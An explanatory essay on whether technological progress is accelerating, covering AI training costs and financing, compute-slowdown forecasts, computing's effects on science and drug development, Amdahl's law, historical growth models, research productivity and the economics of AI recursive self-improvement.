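The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026, when the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If that run cost $500 million and costs kept growing at the same rate, a single run would cost $75 billion in 2030 and about $920 billion in 2032, nearly as much as the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year. By 2036 it would cost $138 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Starting from $200 million would delay each of these dates by only about nine months.

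The slowdown may have started. The cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly twofold a year, although this figure tracks only record-breaking runs and may not match the trend across leading models.

A company's total spending on compute would reach the ceiling sooner than the cost of a single training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI reports that this spending grows fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $1 trillion in a little over two years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they can grow faster than the rest of the industry for only a few more years.

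With a fixed budget, developers could increase training compute only as chips became cheaper. At 49% growth a year, it would take 23 years to repeat the 10,000-fold increase since 2020. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050.

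Companies already borrow heavily for AI. The Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts these firms' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others.

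Investors have also become more nervous. On 5 November 2026, after the Democratic Party's gains in the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Many investors feared that political opposition would delay data centres. UBS analysts estimate that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

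A fall in share prices doesn't cancel orders for chips, but it makes new capital more expensive. This affects smaller firms first, such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record that day. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Events in the autumn weakened that argument, though Anthropic's spending was still rising quickly.

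### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect on AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

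Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A positive β means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so slower growth in compute also slows improvement in the algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

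In OpenAI's spending projections, compute grows more slowly from about 2028. One estimate based on these projections is that AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the earlier trend implied. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than that trend implied, because more of the required progress falls after the slowdown.

The model treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute. Adding human researchers as an input changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%. Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumed link between compute and time horizon on only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The link held fairly well, with some levelling off at the top. If that levelling off is real,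 the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The model started from the assumption that time horizons double every seven months, but by November 2026 METR was reporting a doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth in training compute has not sped up to match, which counts against time horizons being strictly proportional to compute. A slowdown in compute could still delay progress, but the model's dates are no longer a good guide to when.

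### Has a new paradigm taken over?

Kurzweil argues that when computing reaches such limits, a new paradigm replaces the old one. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over from it, a prediction that can now be checked.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, and Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023 is almost the same. These newer chips are still silicon integrated circuits. Manufacturers improved them by designing them for the arithmetic that AI uses, lowering the precision of that arithmetic, and joining several pieces of silicon. They also stack memory in layers, which partly fulfils Kurzweil's forecast, although processors still rely mainly on a single layer of transistors. Price-performance has therefore kept its long-run pace without the new paradigm Kurzweil thought it would need,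 but it hasn't accelerated as he expected it to under a new paradigm.

The end of Dennard scaling around 2005 is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's argument. Two decades later, no new technology has brought back the rapid rise in clock speeds. Manufacturers compensated by running more processors in parallel, which helps only with work that can be divided among them. A replacement for silicon would also need new factories, so even if it arrived soon, it would do little to ease the shortages of money, power and construction time that companies face this decade.

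## How does cheaper computing speed up other fields?

Cheaper computing speeds up another field when calculation can replace slower work. An aircraft designer, for example, can simulate the airflow over a wing instead of building a model and testing it in a wind tunnel. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. It still needed those 11 tests because much of the turbulence around a wing is too fine to simulate in full.

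Computers can also search far more candidates than people could test. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules whose effect on bacteria they had measured. They used it to score more than 100 million other molecules and tested 23 of the most promising in the laboratory. Eight worked against bacteria.

Robots can speed up the physical side of such a search. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist who needed half a day for each would have taken 344 days. Most such gains come from handling many samples at once and working around the clock, since the reactions themselves are no faster.

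### Calculations with a deadline

Some calculations are useless unless they finish in time. In 1922, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published his attempt to calculate six hours of weather by hand. The arithmetic took about six weeks, and the result was badly wrong. In 1950, a team that included von Neumann produced a simplified 24-hour forecast on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in about 24 hours. This barely kept pace with the weather, but somewhat faster machines made the method practical. Swedish forecasters began issuing regular computer forecasts in 1954.

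Progress after that was steady. Peter Bauer and colleagues (2015) found that weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Although computing power grew exponentially over the same period, forecasts improved only linearly, partly because small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly as a simulation runs.

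Sandberg uses the term "time compression" to mean that computational tasks take less and less time relative to everything else. He points out that its effects often come suddenly, when a calculation becomes faster than some human or mechanical process. A person takes minutes to plan a car journey, and computers could already do it within that time in the 1990s. Driving requires decisions within seconds, and Sandberg estimates that computers became fast enough for it in 2006. Airbag electronics have 15 to 30 milliseconds to react to a crash, which dedicated circuits could already manage in the early 1970s. Faster computers have since improved all three, but no later improvement mattered as much as first becoming fast enough for the task.

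### Genomes and proteins

Cheap computing lets biologists find patterns in very large datasets. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, and computers work out how the fragments fit together. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and about $3 billion to sequence the human genome, and the sequence still had gaps when the project ended in 2003. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $9 million in 2007, roughly the pace of Moore's law. By 2022 it was about $500.

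The cost of sequencing a genome fell much faster after 2007, mainly because new chemistry and optics let a machine read millions of DNA fragments at once. The fragments were very short, so the machines would have been of little use without cheap computers to piece them together. In 2025, a team from Roche, the Broad Institute and Boston Children's Hospital sequenced and analysed a genome in under four hours, fast enough to help diagnose a critically ill newborn the same day.

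Interpreting a genome remains harder than sequencing it. AlphaGenome, a model that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2026, can analyze up to a million letters of DNA at once and predict how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. Doctors still need evidence from patients to know whether such a change causes disease.

Protein research changed more abruptly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2020, laboratories had determined the shapes of about 170,000 proteins. That year, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could, in a contest where the entrants did not know the experimental results. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

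Researchers have since turned to how proteins interact with other molecules. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts the shape of a protein joined to DNA or to a possible drug. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and their collaborators released in 2025, estimates how tightly a drug will bind. It is nearly as accurate as detailed physical simulations and about 1,000 times faster. In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs reported that its unreleased system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with molecules unlike those in its training data.

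AlphaFold depended on an archive of protein structures that biologists had been building since 1971, and on the large sequence databases that cheap DNA sequencing made possible. Few fields have data of that quality. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that scientists often leave failed experiments and important details out of their papers, which makes the published record a poor source of training data.

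### Mathematics and software

AI can work especially fast when a computer can check its results automatically. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Mathematicians leave out steps their readers will find obvious, but Lean needs all of them, so formalising a proof, or translating it into Lean's language, used to take years. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), 15 people spent six years formalising the odd-order theorem, a result about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry.

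That theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalised the whole classification in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published work. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

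Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents formalised the theorem in about eleven days, a task mathematicians had also expected to take years. In both cases the agents started from proofs that people had found, so these times do not show how quickly AI could have discovered the proofs itself.

Automatic checking lets an unreliable AI system produce reliable work without a person having to read each attempt. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

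The same method works for software. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents security proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

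Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned the fuzzing tests into precise statements and proved that no input up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs are about 180 million lines long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

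These proofs guarantee less than the one for seL4. They cover 239 test programs in a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, whereas seL4's developers proved that their code does what its specification requires. Their 20 person-years of work produced a stronger guarantee, so dividing one project's effort by the other's would not fairly measure the speed-up.

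As proofs become cheaper, deciding what to prove takes up more of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions, because a proof does not reveal errors in either. Python, for example, has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026) describe in *Formalizing CPython* how AI agents rewrote functions from Python's standard interpreter in Lean and tested each version against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The agents have covered 16% of the interpreter so far and produced 418 bug reports.

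AI models can also take over some expert reasoning in fields without a proof checker. Bengio and colleagues report that models improved especially on complex problems in mathematics, software and science when developers let them use more computing power to work out each answer. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe one case in which an AI agent took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between two sets of samples. Two specialist facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for the same job. But scientists may then need weeks in the laboratory to find out whether those genes matter.

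### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job does nothing for the rest. If a fraction f of the original time becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Suppose computation takes up 60% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster. The speedup for the whole project is S = 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5. A project that took 100 weeks now takes 40.6, and 40 of those weeks go to work other than computation. Making the computers another 100 times faster would save only about four more days.

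AI agents face the same limit when they divide up a task. 韩 describes a system, FormaTheoria, that took about seven months to formalise four theorems on the way to the full classification of finite simple groups. It worked on independent tasks in parallel but changed shared results one at a time to keep them consistent. This made the work 4.2 times faster than doing everything in sequence.

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an imaginary three-year biomedical project. It consists of 24 months of mental work, such as planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of experiments. Three of those 12 months are waiting time that nobody can shorten, such as the time cells need to grow.

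| Speed-up of mental work | Speed-up of other laboratory work | Project length | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 months | 1× |
| 2× | 2× | 19.5 months | 1.8× |
| 100× | None | 12.2 months | 3× |
| 100× | 25× | 3.6 months | 10× |

Even if all the other work took no time, the three months of waiting would limit the overall speed-up to 12-fold. Hebenstreit and colleagues base the twofold rates on what current AI can do and the higher rates on the best results for particular tasks. They also asked eight senior researchers about the higher rates, and seven thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. All eight expected that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately.

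Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same job in the same way. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on larger problems, so computation stays a large part of the work and the speed-up keeps growing. Researchers can also replace slow steps with calculation, as Boeing did with its wind-tunnel tests. A field's gain from cheaper computing therefore depends largely on how many of its slow steps people can replace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

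### Drug development

One company said it used AI to choose a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years, according to Hebenstreit and colleagues. But drugs must also be tested in people, which takes years. If a drug needed five years of laboratory research and then seven years of trials and regulatory review, using AI to cut the research to 18 months would reduce the total from 12 years to 8.5, making development only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant laboratory research would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

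In 2025, the company, Insilico Medicine, published results from a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients, more than four years after choosing the candidate. The drug still needed larger trials.

Some of the delay in testing comes from money and procedure rather than biology. Moderna and US government scientists designed their Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome. US regulators authorised it that December. Developers had overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and the virus was spreading so widely that the main trial quickly recorded enough infections to show that the vaccine worked.

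AI might help more by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if no trial ran faster. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This was above the industry average. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. Few AI-discovered drugs had reached the second phase, so these figures could change considerably.

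### What studies of scientists have measured

The best direct test of AI in a laboratory found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn and carry out standard biology procedures. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. So few people finished in either group that the difference could easily be due to chance.

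AI seemed to help with some steps. Participants who used it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial tested beginners in mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much newer models help experienced scientists.

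Beginners gained much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast fits Amdahl's law, because better answers alone do not give a beginner the practical skill to run an experiment.

Studies of scientific publishing find larger effects, but they cannot show that AI caused them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) discusses Kusumegi and colleagues' analysis of 2.1 million preprints, in which researchers who appeared to use AI produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. They inferred AI use from the papers' wording, and Renault and colleagues replied that this method cannot show how much of the increase, if any, came from AI.

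*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, though productive researchers may be more likely to adopt AI. The same study found that AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics across science, as researchers moved towards areas that already had plenty of data.

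## Has technological change as a whole been accelerating?

Technology as a whole has no unit of measurement, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Historians can date milestones and look at the gaps between them, but they have to decide which events count. Counting inventions avoids that choice, but it gives the transistor the same weight as a minor improvement. Economists measure how much people produce from a given amount of work and equipment, which leaves out benefits that nobody pays for. These methods give different results, especially for the past fifty years.

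### Lists of milestones

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) charts major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the Web. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as continual acceleration.

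A list of events can produce that line even without any acceleration. If someone picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, the gaps are 900,000 years, 90,000 years, 9,000 years and so on, which form a perfectly straight line. Anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones will tend to write such a list. The gap after an event also cannot be longer than the time since that event, so recent events must have short gaps.

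In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly made the related objection that the chart would have put the singularity in 1800 if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it that year. The journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) and asked why the singularity had not already arrived. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on a chart with two logarithmic scales is invalid, and that exponential growth has to be shown on a linear time axis. He is right, but this also means that the chart's straight line is not evidence of exponential growth.

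Kurzweil's better defence is that fifteen lists by different people show the same pattern, but the lists agree mostly about biological evolution and early human history. Their agreement therefore gives little evidence of whether technology has sped up in the past hundred years. Several of the lists contain little or no modern technology. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list covers the history of life and has no event after the arrival of modern humans, which it dates to 100,000 years ago. The American Museum of Natural History's list ends with Columbus. The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected most of the lists, found that only one of his twelve outside sources, Carl Sagan's, covered the twentieth century, and it puts the century's science and technology into a single entry. Modis therefore added a list of his own.

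### Two arguments that change is slowing

Modis used these lists to argue that acceleration was ending. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, grouped 302 dates into 28 milestones and assumed that all 28 were equally important. He defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then

ΔC = I / ΔT,

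where I is the importance shared by all the milestones and ΔT is the number of years to the next. An S-curve fitted the results somewhat better than an exponential, and it put the fastest change at around 1990. The exponential still fitted acceptably.

In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis points out that the exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve predicted the next one for about 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) instead dates the arrival of AI to 2023 and expects the next milestone in about 2050.

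Modis's dates do not yet show a slowdown. He puts the internet in 1995, 46 years after the previous milestone and 28 years before AI, so the latest gap is the shortest on the list. He cannot use his formula to calculate a value for AI until the next milestone happens, so the decline he predicts comes entirely from extending the curve. Some of his other S-curve forecasts have been wrong. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% of the population within ten years, but by 2022 about two thirds of the whole world was online.

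In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's total by world population. The curve he fitted peaked in 1873. He predicted that by 2024 the rate would fall below three events a year per billion people, which was the highest rate during the Dark Ages.

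Huebner divides the number of innovations by world population. His source lists more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but population grew even faster, so his result suggests that the average person invented less while technology as a whole advanced faster. World population also includes many people who never had the schooling or money to invent anything. What the list counts as one innovation is also questionable, since it includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions.

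To address the population problem, Huebner also counted patents granted to US residents per head of the US population. According to Reason (2005), this rate peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. By 2019 it had passed the 1915 peak. US residents received about 167,000 patents for inventions that year, or roughly 510 per million people, and Huebner's chart only goes up to 400. But the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent law changed a great deal over the period, so neither the fall nor the recovery is a reliable measure of invention.

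A much larger count gives the opposite result. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 54,079 innovations described in Wikipedia. The number per year rises sharply from the eighteenth century, and the number per person has also increased enormously over the very long run. That rate has risen steadily in the United States for two centuries but stagnated in Britain after the first Industrial Revolution. Wikipedia's editors may know more about recent inventions than old ones, which would exaggerate the rise. The data stop at 1999 because Wikipedia's coverage of later innovations may still be incomplete.

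### Growth over two million years

Economic output avoids the need to choose events. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output as a series of steady growth rates, each much faster than the one before. One version has four terms:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
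| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| A transition | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson later rounded the three main doubling times to 250,000, 900 and 15 years. In his account, growth is exponential most of the time and accelerates only when a new way of producing things takes over. Econlib (2008) quotes him as saying that if a fourth way of producing things followed the same pattern, the economy would double every week to every month, though this forecast is based on only two earlier transitions.

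A hyperbola describes the same history as one of continuous acceleration. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next took longer. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for his four modes. The modes fit better partly because they have more adjustable numbers, with a separate starting level and growth rate for each mode.

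The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola in 1993. For most of history, better technology fed more people without making them richer, so population P rose in proportion to technology A. If more people have more ideas, and each person's ideas build on existing ones, then

dA/dt ∝ P × A ∝ A².

This is the equation behind von Foerster's population curve. It stopped applying when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at just over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%.

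The early data are too poor to decide between steady modes and a hyperbola. Estimates of ancient output are mostly derived from estimates of population. The evidence for the hunting mode in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* is little more than a rise from about 10,000 people to 4 million over two million years, which is a doubling every 230,000 years if growth was steady. A commenter on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had built a formal growth model wrote that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. Growth was clearly much faster in 1960 than in 1700, and faster in 1700 than in the Stone Age, whichever curve is right.

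### Productivity since the 1970s

The countries with the most advanced technology have better statistics, and these show a slowdown. Total factor productivity is output divided by a weighted combination of labour and capital. It rises when people get more from the same work and equipment, which makes it the closest economic measure of technology. The economist Robert Gordon estimated in 2016 that it grew by 1.9% a year in the United States between 1920 and 1970 but by 0.6% a year between 1970 and 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0% in the decade to 2004, as companies learned to use computers and the internet, and then fell to 0.4% in the decade to 2014.

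Growth also slowed in Western Europe. Some of the region's rapid growth after the Second World War came from adopting American methods, which a country can do only once. In Britain, output per hour grew by about 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis and by about 0.5% a year afterwards.

Free services such as online search and maps, which official output barely counts, seem to be worth too little to explain the gap. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the US slowdown since 2004 had cost roughly $3 trillion a year in lost output, and the estimates he reviewed of the value of uncounted digital services were much lower.

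US productivity figures have since improved. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that it had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, and he saw this as a sign that AI was beginning to raise productivity. But output per hour can also rise because companies buy more equipment or because the least productive jobs disappear. One good year is also weak evidence of a new trend, since productivity jumped in 2020 and then fell in 2022.

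In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, also published in February 2026, about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Neither study covers the more capable AI agents released later in 2026. AI may account for some of the recent improvement, but the national figures cannot separate its effect from those of other causes.

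### How ideas produce growth

Hanson describes two opposing forces on growth, according to Econlib. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. The economist Charles Jones put both into one equation:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is the number of researchers. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, they produce fewer. The exponent φ is positive if existing knowledge helps people make new discoveries, and negative if discoveries get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

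Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = θ × L^λ / A^(1−φ).

If φ is exactly 1, A disappears from the right-hand side, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves. The growth rate then falls unless L rises to offset it. To keep g constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^(1−φ), so

g = λn / (1 − φ),

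where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Old ideas can help new research a great deal, with φ at 0.5 for example, and growth will still fade if the number of researchers stops rising.

Figures that Hanson took from a 1963 book by the historian Derek de Solla Price are consistent with this. The number of US engineers was doubling every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20, so the number of engineers quadrupled each time discoveries doubled.

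### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

By 2014, it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at the same rate, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year.

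Bloom and colleagues found the same decline elsewhere. Crop yields grew at a fairly steady rate while seed research rose several-fold, and by one measure more than twentyfold for corn. New drug approvals per researcher fell to about a fifth of their 1970 level. In the US economy as a whole, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen about 41-fold.

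The whole-economy figure alone could be misleading, because researchers might be spreading out over more kinds of products without becoming less productive at improving any one of them, which is why studies of single products matter. But the finding that ideas became "harder to find" depends on measuring progress in percentages, since it means only that each further doubling took more research. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so in absolute terms each researcher in 2014 was adding far more transistors to a chip every year than one in 1971.

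The extra research effort needed differs greatly between fields. If λ is 1, each doubling of technology requires 2^(1−φ) times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate. For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or 14% with each doubling. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is about 3, so each doubling requires more than eight times as many researchers. Chip makers achieved the increase they needed, but the economy as a whole did not.

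### Why living standards grow more slowly than computing

Cheaper computing raises living standards in proportion to how much people spend on it, which is Amdahl's law applied to a budget. If a household spends 5% of its income on computing and the price falls to zero, the things it used to buy cost 5% less in total. The household gains more if it uses the cheaper computing for new purposes, but it still has to pay for housing, food and care.

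The same calculation works for the world economy. Capital spending on AI is nearly $1 trillion a year, or a little under 1% of world output. When price-performance rises by 49%, the same amount of computing costs a third less. This saves about 0.3% of world output a year, which is useful but small compared with the economy's annual growth of about 3%. If AI spending rose to a tenth of world output and chips kept improving at that rate, the yearly saving would be more than 3% of output, enough to match current growth.

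## Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Cheaper computing would raise growth far more if computers also produced new ideas. This would most likely start in AI research, because much of the work is writing code and running experiments on computers, and researchers can use each improvement immediately. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

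### When the loop runs away

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a method that gets the same result with half the compute. The company can then run twice as many copies of its model on the chips it already has, or train a more capable model. If these models can do research, they find further improvements sooner, and those improvements make still more research possible.

AI that helps improve itself will not necessarily cause explosive progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost every technology helps improve itself in some way. They ask whether AI could reach "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if an AI company added no people or chips.

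The equation that economists use for the production of ideas, dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ, gives a condition for this. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and L the research effort. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Then L = cA for some constant c, and

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ+φ).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

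g = θ × c^λ × A^(λ+φ−1).

If λ + φ is greater than 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as saying that

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1.

The ratio r is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, one doubling of effort leads to more than one doubling of A, which supplies more than one doubling of effort. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

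The table compares two values of r. In both cases λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | r = 0.8 (φ = 0.25) | r = 1.2 (φ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling | 11% longer than the last | 7% shorter than the last |
| First 10 doublings | 17 years | 7.5 years |
| First 20 doublings | 64 years | 11 years |
| Infinite in finite time? | No | Yes, after 15 years |

Physical limits would stop the process before anything reached infinity. The condition doesn't determine how soon growth becomes dramatic. With r at 1.2, the sixth doubling still takes more than eight months.

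Estimates of r vary widely. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of chip researchers doubled about four times, which gives an r of 5, but the chips did not do the research. For the whole US economy, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies an r of about a third. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 model, so either outcome in the table is possible.

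Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop more directly, using Epoch AI's index of model capability. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since companies launched coding agents. By that estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026, though they think it is getting stronger. In their models, even fully automated research slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if something else the research needs runs short. This contradicts Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

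### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a study of one company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

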